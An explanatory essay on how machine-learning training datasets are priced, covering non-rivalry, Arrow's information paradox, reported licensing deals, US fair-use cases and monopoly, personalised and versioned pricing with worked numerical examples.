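# Pricing machine-learning training datasets when sellers have monopoly power

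## Why is a training dataset harder to price than an ordinary good?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Those examples are its training dataset: web pages for a chatbot, labelled X-rays for a diagnostic tool, or recorded driving for a self-driving car. Many developers gather datasets themselves or take them from the public internet. Others buy them from publishers, hospitals, online forums and firms that produce data to order.

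A developer that "buys" a training dataset usually gets a copy of the files, or a connection through which to read them, and a licence that limits what it may do with the data and for how long. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that in most large deals the buyer pays for access over a fixed period, while the seller keeps ownership and can license the same material to others. The developer pays because it expects the data to improve its model, and the better model to earn or save money. Its willingness to pay, the most it would pay rather than go without the data, sets a ceiling on the price. For a tonne of steel, the cost of making one more tonne also sets a useful floor, but supplying a dataset to one more buyer costs close to nothing, and the developer's willingness to pay is very hard to determine.

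### Non-rivalry and the first copy

As Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, data are non-rival, meaning that many firms can use the same location histories, medical records or driving data at once without leaving less for others. Rice is a rival good, because a kilogram that one person eats is no longer available to anyone else. Non-rivalry removes the scarcity that normally helps to set a price. If a mill has a thousand sacks of rice and buyers want two thousand, the price rises until demand matches supply. A dataset can't run short in this way, so a shortage arises only if the seller charges too much for some buyers or refuses to sell to them.

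A training dataset is also harder to price because it costs a lot to produce but little to copy. Suppose a company spends 2 million dollars collecting medical images and paying doctors to label them, then 50 dollars delivering the files to each customer. The average cost per copy is 100,050 dollars with twenty customers and 2,050 dollars with a thousand. *A Survey on Data Pricing* (Pei, 2020) describes the same pattern for information goods in general, whose unit cost can approach zero given enough sales. The seller therefore can't calculate the cost per copy without knowing how many customers there will be, and that number depends on the price.

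In a competitive market for an ordinary good, the price tends toward marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, because a seller that charges more loses its customers to a rival that charges slightly less. A bakery can operate at that price because its last loaves of the day cost more to make than the early ones, since they require overtime or a second oven. A price that covers the last loaf therefore earns a margin on the others, which helps pay for the bakery. The image company earns no such margin because every copy costs the same 50 dollars to deliver. If it charges 50 dollars, a thousand customers pay 50,000 dollars, which only covers delivery, so a company that foresees that it won't recover the 2 million dollars spent on the dataset will not make it.

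The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that existing information does the most good when it is free apart from the cost of transmitting it, but that a price of zero gives nobody a reason to produce it. Suppose a university laboratory would get 500 dollars' worth of use out of the images, which cost 50 dollars to deliver. If the company charges 2,050 dollars, the laboratory won't buy them, and 450 dollars of benefit are lost even though serving the laboratory would have deprived no one. If the company charges 50 dollars, the laboratory will buy them, but the company cannot recover its costs.

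Jones and Tonetti had the same problem when they modeled a data economy. They wanted to include perfectly competitive data dealers, who take the market price as given. But a dealer who can buy one copy and resell it without limit makes unlimited profit at any positive price, so Jones and Tonetti found no equilibrium in which dealers sell a positive and finite amount. They instead modeled a single intermediary whose profit stays at zero because a newcomer could replace it at almost no cost.

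### Copying and resale

A seller can also lose its monopoly on a dataset by selling it because, as Arrow noted, any one purchaser can reproduce information at little or no cost. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020) found in *Reselling Information* that when buyers are free to resell, even a seller who starts out as the only holder earns a substantial sum from at most one buyer. After that sale, the seller's further earnings fall toward zero. Intuitively, there are now two suppliers of an identical good that costs nothing to copy, and each can undercut the other.

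Ali and colleagues also found an equilibrium in which the seller earns as much as it would if resale were banned. The seller first sells tokens that have no value in themselves and releases the information only after every buyer has paid, so the scheme works only if all the buyers pay in advance.

A licence that forbids resale aims at the same result by law, but it works only to the extent that the seller can catch offenders. Pei observes that a buyer can process and transform data until resale becomes hard to detect. Arrow doubted that any amount of legal protection could make information fully ownable, since using it productively reveals at least part of it.

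Still, Jones and Tonetti (2019), in the working-paper version of their study, argue that data are easier to keep from others than ideas are. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but a data owner can encrypt a large dataset and monitor access to it. Carmakers, for example, apply publicly known machine-learning methods to their own private driving records. Without this control over access, a seller could hardly maintain a monopoly over a dataset for long.

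### The same records, different buyers

Since cost gives so little guidance, the natural alternative is to base the price on the benefit to the buyer, but that benefit varies enormously between buyers. *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021) lists this variation among the properties that set data apart. Another is that the value of data is combinatorial, meaning that it depends on which other data the buyer can combine with it. A file of scans and a separate file of diagnoses may each be nearly useless to the developer of a diagnostic tool, but very valuable together.

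A formula from Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*, makes the dependence exact for a simple case. A buyer wants to estimate an unknown quantity, such as next month's demand for a product. Its estimate starts with some precision $\tau$, where precision means one divided by the variance, so that a higher number is a surer estimate. Each record from the seller adds an amount $t$ to the precision, and $t$ depends on how closely the data bear on this buyer's question. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then $x$ records bring the variance down from $1/\tau$ to $1/(\tau + tx)$. Write $v$ for the money that the buyer gains from each unit of variance removed, and the records are worth

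$$v\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - \frac{1}{\tau + tx}\right).$$

Here is what the formula gives for one set of 100 records and four imaginary buyers:

| Buyer | Starting precision $\tau$ | Gain per record $t$ | Dollars per unit of variance $v$ | Worth of the 100 records in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1 | 0.01 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Firm that already holds 300 such records | 4 | 0.01 | 1 million | 50,000 |
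| Newcomer with a loosely related task | 1 | 0.001 | 1 million | about 91,000 |
| Much larger firm that already holds 300 such records | 4 | 0.01 | 20 million | 1,000,000 |

The files are the same in every row. They are worth a tenth as much to a buyer that already has similar data, but the highest bidder is such a firm, because a small improvement earns its business twenty times as much. The seller cannot directly observe any of these numbers. According to *Data Market Platforms* (2020), sellers usually choose a price without knowing what buyers would pay, and buyers accept it without knowing how useful the data will be.

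### More data of one kind

The drop from $500,000 to $50,000 between the first two rows shows diminishing returns, but only because the formula measures the fall in variance. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues mostly use the rise in precision instead, and by that measure the hundredth record adds exactly as much as the first. Both measures rank every possible purchase in the same order, so the choice between them doesn't matter to a buyer with a fixed budget. It matters a great deal when deciding how large the budget should be, which is a reason to look at what happens in actual training.

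For language models the evidence comes in the form of scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The best known, the Chinchilla law, gives a model's loss (roughly, its average error in predicting text that was not in its training data) as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ the number of tokens, words or pieces of words, in the training data. The remaining letters are constants. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the three terms as the part of language that is unpredictable in any case, the part that the model was too small to learn, and the part that the data were too few to teach. Buying data shrinks only the last of these. One more token lowers the loss by about $\beta B / D^{1+\beta}$,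 an amount that gets smaller as $D$ grows and never quite reaches zero.

How fast it shrinks depends on $\beta$. Jones and Tonetti fitted a curve of this type to published results in image recognition, most of them from a study that varied the dataset from 10 million to 300 million images, and obtained exponents between 0.033 and 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. At the mean, a developer whose model is wrong 20 percent of the time can reduce that to 16.6 percent by multiplying its data by ten, and to 13.7 percent by doing so again. The first step adds nine times the original stock of images and removes 3.4 percentage points of error, while the second adds ninety times the original stock and removes 2.9. Each image added in the second step therefore reduces the error rate by about a twelfth as much as one added in the first.

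The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Patrick Bajari and colleagues on Amazon's weekly sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of history for that product, but did not seem to improve much as the number of products in the category grew.

A developer that is short of text can also train on its own text again. In experiments on web text, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second pass over the same data was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average worth of the repeated tokens fell to half after between four and ten passes, later for runs with more training per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues report that additional passes eventually make the model worse, and that this happens sooner for large models. A seller of ordinary text therefore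 competes with the text the buyer already has, which at first is nearly as useful as new text. A seller without rivals can expect to charge more for data on a subject that the buyer's text does not cover.

All of these measurements are in units of error, so they don't show what the data is worth in dollars. In Jones and Tonetti's example, a little driving data may be enough for a car to brake in an emergency, while a lot more may let it drive on highways. A small fall in error that makes a new use like this possible could be worth more than all the earlier falls together. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat the link between technical scaling laws and economic returns as an open question, which seems right.

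### Arrow's information paradox

A buyer could settle much of this by trying the data before paying, but Arrow saw why a seller would object. The buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, and by then, in Arrow's words, "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Arrow expected buyers who have not seen the information to judge it by the average value of similar information in the past. They will then overpay for some items and pass up others they should have bought.

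Buyers who offer a price based on average quality can drive good datasets out of the market. Suppose half the datasets in a field are worth 100,000 dollars to a developer and half are worth 20,000, but the developer cannot tell which are which. It will pay at most the average, 60,000. If the owners of the good datasets will not sell for less than 70,000, they leave the market. The developer realizes that only the poor datasets remain and lowers its offer to 20,000. Economists call this adverse selection, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas consider it a severe problem in the data trade.

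Buyers need to inspect a dataset to judge its value, but inspection can give them what the seller is trying to sell. Copying makes this paradox worse for data than for most other things. Inspecting a house leaves it with the seller, and an inventor's idea still needs work after someone hears it, but a developer that opens a dataset on its own machines has a perfect replica, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas stress. Showing the buyer only a few rows would be safer for the seller but may reveal very little about the data's value, because data are useful for what one can derive from them, which Cong and colleagues describe as difficult to verify in advance. The surest test is to train a model on the records, but a developer that has done so already has the better model. Even full inspection does not establish whether the seller had the right to sell the data, since the files do not show copyright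 clearance or the consent of the people in them.

Arrow added that the paradox goes away if the seller can keep its property rights in the *use* of the information, which matters for licensing. Sellers try to partly achieve this by offering samples and tests under their control.

### Wide use, and why owners hold back

Even an owner who has kept its data secure and convinced buyers of their value may prefer not to sell, and Jones and Tonetti attribute this to competition. In their model, many firms each make their own variety of a product, and each unit consumers use generates one unit of data, as each mile driven does for a carmaker. More data make a firm more productive, and since data are non-rival, the whole industry could learn from every firm's customers at once. A diagnostic program trained on scans from all the country's patients, for example, would be better than one trained on a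 single hospital's. But the more data a firm sells, the more likely a newcomer is to displace it. Consumers lose little when that happens, because the product survives under a new owner, but the firm's shareholders lose heavily.

Under the baseline settings in the 2019 working paper, the best policy, after allowing for people's dislike of losing privacy, is to share 56 percent of data with other firms. If firms own the data, they sell 13 percent, and the welfare loss is equivalent to everyone giving up about 7 percent of their consumption. If consumers own the data and can sell them to any firm, they sell 49 percent and the loss nearly vanishes. A complete ban on sales is by far the worst policy, with welfare at 40 percent of the optimum.

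Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration, not as an estimate for any real economy, and two of their assumptions limit how well the model applies to training datasets. First, data in the model are a free by-product of sales, so the model does not address how a seller would recover 2 million dollars spent on images and labels. Its finding that wide use is good therefore does not show who would pay for the collection. Second, firms in the model have a motive to hoard data because they compete with their own data customers. A photograph archive that sells only to developers in other lines of business has much less to fear from a sale, and would exclude buyers mainly through its price.

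### Where non-rivalry runs out

A training dataset may lose value even though its files stay intact however many people use them, and some of that loss comes with age. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), over half of the time-dependent facts in fast-moving fields can become outdated within months of the training cutoff. Old data can also outweigh newer findings in training. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested eight large language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, and the models often gave the outdated answer because older literature dominated their training text. A fixed archive of news or medicine therefore loses value over time, while a seller can charge each year for a feed that adds new material.

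When a benchmark leaks, one developer's use of the data does harm another's. A benchmark is a set of test questions that developers use to measure a model, and it works only if the model has not seen the answers. Once the questions and answers get into widely used training data, high scores are no longer evidence of ability. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list leakage among the forms of contamination that make data partly rival in practice.

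Competition between buyers probably has the largest effect on price. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that data can become less useful to a company when its competitors get the same data, though it may become more useful when collaborators do. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) considers a case in which two rival firms buy data to improve their models, and each firm's gain depends on how its model performs relative to the other's.

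This affects whether the seller earns more from one exclusive licence or two ordinary ones. Suppose a dataset brings a firm 100 dollars if its rival lacks it and 40 if both have it. If a firm without the data loses nothing, two ordinary licences bring in at most 80, so the seller does better with one exclusive licence at 100. If instead a firm loses 30 when only its rival has the data, an exclusive licence is worth 130 to either firm, the gain of 100 plus the loss avoided. But each firm will also pay up to 70 for an ordinary licence, the gain of 40 plus the same avoided loss, and two of those bring in 140. A seller may therefore license a non-rival good to one buyer or to all of them, for reasons unrelated to the cost of copying it.

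### Four kinds of market

How much of a buyer's willingness to pay ends up with the seller depends on who else is selling and who else wants to buy. Cong and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- In a monopoly, one supplier has enough market power to set whatever price maximises its profit.
- In an oligopoly, a small number of suppliers dominate the market, and the price that each one sets affects the sales of the others.
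- Under strong competition, no supplier has the power to set a profit-maximising price, and prices tend toward marginal cost.
- In a monopsony, a single buyer faces all the sellers.

Whether a data seller is a monopolist depends on the buyer's task. A hospital group with the only large collection of scans of a rare disease is a monopolist to a developer building a tool to diagnose that disease, even if hundreds of other medical datasets are on sale. A laboratory with the only matching genetic records may be a second monopolist in the same market, and the developer may need both datasets. A company training a general chatbot could probably do without either.

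## Who sells training data, and how much power do sellers have?

Training data come mainly from publishers, online platforms, image and music libraries, firms that hire experts to write examples, and owners of specialist databases. A seller can charge well above the cost of delivery only if the buyer cannot get the same data, or data nearly as good, elsewhere.

### What protects each seller

Publishers of news, books and journals rely on copyright because a program can copy what a subscriber can read. Their power as sellers therefore depends on what a court would do about the copying. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 public data deals, and 26 of them involve news, more than any other type of content.

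Platforms such as Reddit and Stack Overflow sell text that their users wrote. Their terms of service give them broad rights over the posts, and they control the APIs that developers use to read the posts in bulk. This control is incomplete because brokers copy websites automatically and resell the content, a business that one estimate puts at about $1 billion (Pachal, 2026, *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*).

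Copyright also protects image libraries such as Shutterstock and Freepik, but they compete with one another because one library's photograph of a dog will usually train a model as well as another's. Music catalogues are probably in a similar position, except where a developer wants particular artists.

Firms such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade examples to order. Mercor's annualised revenue was about $450 million in 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, far more than any single content licence brings in. But these firms mostly sell recruitment and quality control, and rivals can also recruit specialists.

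Owners of specialist databases are the best protected from competition. Tempus holds anonymised patient and genetic records that no outsider can read without its permission. Planet Labs photographs the Earth every day, and a new competitor couldn't recreate its past images, such as those of last year's harvest, even with better satellites.

An exclusive contract could in principle raise a seller's price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI as exclusive and write that buyers pay more for exclusivity. News Corp has since signed a three-year deal with Meta worth up to 50 million dollars a year, which Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, dates to March 2026. The OpenAI deal therefore did not stop News Corp from licensing its journalism to one of OpenAI's main competitors, whatever its exclusivity covered.

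### What buyers have paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 deals and described 24 of them in detail. These are some of the amounts they collected:

| Seller | Buyer | Date | Reported amount in dollars | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over 250 million for five years, in cash and credits | News content, uses not separated |
| Tempus | Undisclosed | 2024 | 200 million for three years | Training medical models |
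| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About 60 million a year | Search and training |
| Shutterstock | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | 2021–2024 | 25–30 million per deal, over several years | Training |
| New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | 20–25 million a year | Summaries and training |
| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Perplexity | 2024 | 23 million | Scientific content, in a controlled environment |
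| HarperCollins | Microsoft | November 2024 | 5,000 per book | Training |
| Freepik | Undisclosed | 2024 | About 6 million, or 2–4 cents per image | Training |
| Video makers | OpenAI, Meta | January 2025 | 1–4 per minute | Training |

The Wiley figure comes from a company filing, and the New York Times figure comes partly from one. The Reddit and Freepik figures are less firm because they come from press reports. Jia and colleagues give $44 million for a Wiley deal with an unnamed technology company and $25 million to $50 million for each of four Shutterstock deals from 2024. The other four Shutterstock deals they list have no public amount. They also list a recurring payment of $72.8 million for Tempus, which would be close to the figure in the table if it covers one year.

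Only 16 of the 73 deals listed by Jia and colleagues have a public price. Those prices total $677.3 million, but this is a poor measure of the market's size because it combines five years of payments to News Corp with one year of payments to Reddit. News Corp alone accounts for 37 percent of the total. Four of the listed deals are really disputes in or near court, such as the one between the New York Times and OpenAI.

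At the HarperCollins price of 5,000 dollars a book, a developer could buy only a little of a large model's training text. A book of 100,000 words is roughly 133,000 tokens. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the stock of public internet text at around 15 trillion tokens, which is equal to about 112 million such books and would cost some 560 billion dollars at that price. HarperCollins can get that price only from a developer that wants to add a modest number of good books to text it got for almost nothing.

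Little of the money reaches the people who made the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count 7 of the 24 detailed deals as paying creators and the other 17 as rewarding only intermediaries. But their own entries mark only nine of those 17 as paying creators nothing. The other eight include unclear cases, a company takeover and a legal settlement that does pay authors. Jia and colleagues found revenue sharing in 6 of 73 deals. The amount is public in only one, the HarperCollins deal, which gives authors half the fee, or 2,500 dollars per book. Individual writers and photographers are too small for developers to deal with. An exception is *Le Monde*, whose journalists won a 25 percent share through their union.

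Whether a platform paid its users for their posts matters for the price of its data as well as for fairness. If it paid them nothing, it has almost no cost to recover, so its reserve price, the lowest it will accept, could be very low.

### Payments for training and payments for answers

Several contracts in the table cover both training and retrieval. In training, a developer uses an article to adjust the model, which then works without the article. In retrieval, a chatbot looks up the article when a user asks a question, and summarises or displays it. An old archive may be enough for training, but a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs today's articles. Google pays Reddit 60 million dollars a year for both uses. No public figure divides the sum, so it is at best an upper limit on what Google pays for training.

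Newer deals lean toward retrieval. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, a former manager of content licensing, discusses 99 deals he has logged. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. By September 2026 training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. The real decline may be smaller than these figures suggest, since a deal can include training without emphasising it, and Kelly doesn't think training deals are finished. The trend fits with Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), which notes that news publishers' deals commonly let chatbots refer to articles when answering users' questions.

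Pachal's complaint that buyers set the price is also about retrieval. He cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey's explanation that most content isn't unique enough. A chatbot asked for an enchilada recipe needs only one, however good the others are. The argument is weaker for training, because a model can learn something from additional recipes, though it learns less from each one, which also favors buyers.

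Company accounts rarely show how much licensing revenue comes from AI training. People Inc., the magazine publisher formerly Dotdash Meredith, reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026. According to Davies, the company named Meta and Apple News, a service for human readers, as significant contributors.

### Few buyers as well as few sellers

A seller with unique data still has little bargaining power if only one or two companies would pay much for it. In the list by Jia and colleagues, OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals, Google in 6 and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, in 3. A newspaper that turns OpenAI down loses perhaps a third of the market for its archive, while OpenAI can choose from many other newspapers.

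Non-rivalry weakens this effect because a seller can sell the same data to every buyer in turn. Shutterstock has sold to at least four of the largest technology companies. The group of buyers has also grown since the list ended in 2025. Davies reports that Meta made seven deals with publishers in December 2025 and has now added Condé Nast. News Corp averages at least 50 million dollars a year from OpenAI and may get as much again from Meta, so the price does not seem to have collapsed with the second sale.

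Economists call a market with one seller and one buyer a bilateral monopoly. Suppose a publisher would accept 10 million dollars a year for its archive rather than have no deal, and the only interested developer would pay up to 120 million. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the price they agree on depends on which side can more easily wait or walk away. The reported price therefore reveals little about what the data are worth. An outsider who sees a deal at 50 million can conclude only that the developer valued the archive at that much or more and that the publisher was willing to take that much or less. Kelly calls licensing revenue "gravy", close to pure profit, which makes it attractive to the publisher but also hard to refuse.

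### What else a buyer can do

A developer will pay for a licence only as much as the licence adds to its best alternative. Let $w$ be the worth of the licensed data to the developer, $s$ the worth of the best substitute, $r$ the cost of that substitute, and $u$ the expected cost of using the data without permission. The most the developer will pay is

$$w - \max(0,\; s - r,\; w - u).$$

The zero is the developer's gain from going without the data. If the data are worth $40 million to the developer and it has no alternative, it will pay up to $40 million. If it can get a substitute worth $30 million for $5 million, it would gain $25 million from the substitute, so it will pay at most $15 million for the licence. If it can also use the licensed data without permission at an expected cost of $8 million, it will pay at most $8 million.

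Buyers of ordinary text and images have free substitutes. Common Crawl offers copies of a large part of the public web, and LAION offers images with captions. Some specialist fields also have free collections, such as the Protein Data Bank for protein structures and the European Copernicus programme for satellite images. Copernicus limits what Planet Labs can charge anyone who doesn't need its daily pictures. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that free collections hold down prices in private markets. They do so only as far as they overlap with the data on sale, and no public collection overlaps much with a hospital's private records.

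Developers can also generate synthetic data, meaning examples that a model or a simulation produces. They then buy computing time instead of data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that synthetic data works less well for rare cases and new subjects. Specialist sellers are likely to have unique data in those areas.

A third possibility is to commission a replacement. The cost of doing the work again then limits the seller's price. That cost may be high, but it is finite for anything that experts can write on request, such as an archive of legal questions. Replacing ten years of records about the same patients would take another ten years, however much the buyer spends.

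The startup Ross Intelligence wanted to train a legal search engine and tried to commission a replacement for data from the legal database Westlaw. Westlaw has millions of headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Its owner, Thomson Reuters, refused Ross a licence, according to the company's argument on appeal as summarised in Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross then paid another firm to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. But the writers based their questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, and Thomson Reuters sued.

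Ross could lawfully have had its contractors write the questions from the roughly ten million court opinions it held, which nobody owns. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the appeals court's reply to the argument that using headnotes was quicker: "ease is not a justification for copying". In the formula, $r$ was the wage bill for writing questions from scratch, and Ross had no reason to pay more than that for the headnotes. Thomson Reuters refused to sell and did not want to at any price, because Ross meant to replace Westlaw. This is the motive for hoarding data in Jones and Tonetti's model.

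### Training without a licence

In the United States, the cost of using published work without permission depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted material. Williams wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that the courts had not settled whether fair use covers training.

The clearest win for developers came in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then settled for 1.5 billion dollars, and AP (2026) reports that another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books, at about 3,000 dollars each. Anthropic paid this over pirated copies and not for a licence to train, so it isn't a market price to compare with HarperCollins's 5,000 dollars.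 On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that lawfully buys a book can train on it for the price of the copy.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, also favoured the developer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both judges ruled on the particular evidence before them. It adds that the US Copyright Office expects some training to count as fair use and some not to.

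*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* went the other way. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the appeals court in September that Ross's copying was not fair use, because Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that this was the first decision on AI training by a US appeals court and that dozens of other suits are pending. Ross's engine only returned passages from existing opinions and didn't generate text, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training chatbots is fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in the pending suits almost immediately.

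The *New York Times*'s December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft is still open. Pachal reports that the Justice Department has told the court that training is fair use, but conceded that an output that reconstructs an original work may not be. A publisher could therefore lose its power over the use of its work in training but keep its power over outputs that reconstruct that work.

A simple calculation shows how much the price of a licence depends on these cases. Write $c$ for the cost of lawful copies, $\ell$ for legal fees, $p$ for the chance of losing in court and $d$ for what the developer must pay if it loses, so that

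$$u = c + \ell + pd.$$

Suppose again that a dataset is worth 40 million dollars to a developer and has no substitute. Unlicensed copies cost 1 million, legal fees would be 4 million, and losing in court would cost another 100 million. If the developer thinks it has an even chance of losing, it expects going unlicensed to cost 55 million on average, so it will pay up to the full 40 million for a licence. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, it will pay no more than 15 million. Once the courts have firmly established that training is lawful, it no longer risks a lawsuit and will pay no more than 1 million. Both sides have reason to put off a deal if each expects to win, and Pachal blames this uncertainty for the slow growth of the market in training data.

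The calculation treats losing a lawsuit as only a sum to be paid, which fits a rich company better than a startup. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, four years before any court ruled that its copying was not fair use. A publisher may therefore have considerable power over a small developer even when a large one could ignore its threat to sue.

### Which sellers are monopolists

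The monopoly model fits best where the seller controls access to the data and no one can collect them again. The main examples are patient records, genetic data and long runs of past measurements. Fair use doesn't help a developer that can't get the files, and many companies may want them for different purposes. Databases such as Westlaw have a near-monopoly over developers that need them soon, but the cost of redoing the editorial work limits their price.

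The market for data from large news groups and platforms looks more like one seller facing one buyer, or a handful of each. News Corp and Reddit have material that a developer can't fully replace, and only a few companies can pay tens of millions of dollars for it. The law matters more to bargaining here than for any other sellers of training data, since the public can already see much of what these sellers offer.

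Buyers have more bargaining power than sellers for most other text and images. Freepik's price of 2 to 4 cents per picture is what one would expect if libraries compete with one another and with free collections. Kelly sees medium-sized publishers as squeezed because they have neither the lawyers of large publishers nor the advantage of small ones, which mostly want readers to find them. Some of them may do better through a collective licence. Buyers of expert labelling also have more bargaining power than sellers, as long as several firms can recruit the same people. The sums are large, but most of the money pays for work that the developer could order from someone else.

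## What does a single seller charge, and which buyers go without?

A seller that has no rivals and can't tell its customers apart must charge everyone the same price. Suppose a dataset costs 100 to make and nothing to copy, and five buyers value it at 100, 70, 40, 20 and 10. The seller only needs to consider those five prices, because any price in between sells to the same buyers as the next one up, for less money. In the table, "value lost" is what the dataset would have been worth to the buyers who go without.

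| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Revenue minus cost | Buyer surplus | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| 70 | 2 | 140 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | −20 | 150 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | −50 | 190 | 0 |

The seller charges 70. Cutting the price to 40 would add a third buyer, who would pay 40, but the first two would each pay 30 less, so revenue would fall by 20. Three buyers therefore go without data they value at 70 in total, even though serving them would cost nothing. A single price excludes these buyers whether they place a low value on the data because their business is small or because they already hold similar data.

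The cost of making the dataset is the same in every row, so it affects only whether the seller makes the dataset, not which of these prices it chooses. If the cost were 150, no single price would recover it, and the seller would not make the dataset even though it is worth 240 to the five buyers together. Buyers may therefore benefit if the seller finds a way to collect more than 140, depending on how it does so.

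### Personalised prices

If the seller knew what each buyer would pay, it could charge them 100, 70, 40, 20 and 10. All five would get the data, including the three priced out at 70, and revenue would be 240. No buyer would keep any surplus, so the first would lose the 30 it had when the price was 70. The seller would also have to prevent resale, or the buyer that paid 10 could supply the one that was about to pay 100. Privately negotiated licences are a rough version of this pricing, because the seller can estimate what each customer would pay, though a large customer can bargain for a lower price.

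A seller that makes data to order may not even need to know its customers beforehand. In a model by Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing*, each buyer wants to predict one quantity, such as house prices in a particular town. The seller asks what it is, produces $n$ labelled examples for exactly that question, and charges

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\sigma^2 + n}{\sigma^2},$$

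where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in each label. This fee equals the information that an honest buyer gains, so an honest buyer keeps no surplus. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and three examples, it comes to 0.69. A dishonest buyer gets data for the wrong question. If the question it named has a squared correlation of one half with its real one, the same examples are worth only 0.24 to it. Data made for another question are never worth more to a buyer than their fee, so lying doesn't pay.

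This result holds only if every buyer starts with the same knowledge and puts the same money value on a unit of information. The five buyers above would pay different amounts, and the seller could not learn from their questions which of them values the answer at 100 and which at 10. The firms best able to customise data this way hire experts to write examples, and they have many rivals. For a dataset that already exists, Ai and colleagues give a method whose revenue falls short of the full value by at most $\log \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is larger when the data cover some questions much better than others.

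### Versioning

A seller that can't tell which customers value its product most can get customers to sort themselves by offering a good version and a worse, cheaper one. In *Versioning*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) give the example of a piece of information with 100 potential customers. Forty are impatient and would pay $100 to get it immediately or $40 to get it late. Sixty are patient and would pay $50 or $30. The best single price is $50 for the immediate version, which everyone buys, for revenue of $5,000.

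If the seller offers the delayed version to the other customers for 30 dollars, it can charge impatient customers at most 90 for the immediate version. These customers value the immediate version at 100, but they would gain 10 by buying the delayed one, so they would switch at any price above 90. Forty sales at 90 and sixty at 30 bring in 5,400 dollars, compared with 7,000 under personalised prices.

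The delay saves the seller no money and serves only to make the cheap version unattractive to people who would pay more. If it makes that version worth a dollar less to each impatient customer, the seller can charge a dollar more on forty sales. But if the delayed version is also worth a dollar less to each patient customer, the seller has to cut its price by a dollar, and must cut the immediate version's price by the same amount to keep impatient customers from switching. That loses a dollar on all hundred sales. Extra delay therefore raises profit as long as it hurts impatient customers more than two and a half times as much as patient ones.

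Versioning leaves customers as a group worse off here. Each impatient customer's surplus falls from 50 dollars to 10. Patient customers have no surplus either way, but the version they now get is worth 30 dollars to each of them instead of 50, so total value falls by 1,200 dollars.

That happens because everyone already bought at the single price. In the five-buyer example only two did, and a cheaper version can bring in a third. Suppose the seller also offers an extract, such as the older half of the records, that is worth 30 to each of the first three buyers, 20 to the fourth and 10 to the fifth. With the extract at 30 and the whole dataset at 70, the first two buyers have no reason to switch, the third buys the extract, and revenue rises from 140 to 170. No buyer is worse off, although the last two still buy nothing.

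The same plan fails if every buyer values the extract at half as much as the whole dataset. To sell the extract to the third buyer, the seller must charge no more than 20. The second buyer values the extract at 35 and would gain 15 by switching to it. To keep that buyer from switching, the seller must cut the price of the whole dataset to 55, and revenue falls to 130.

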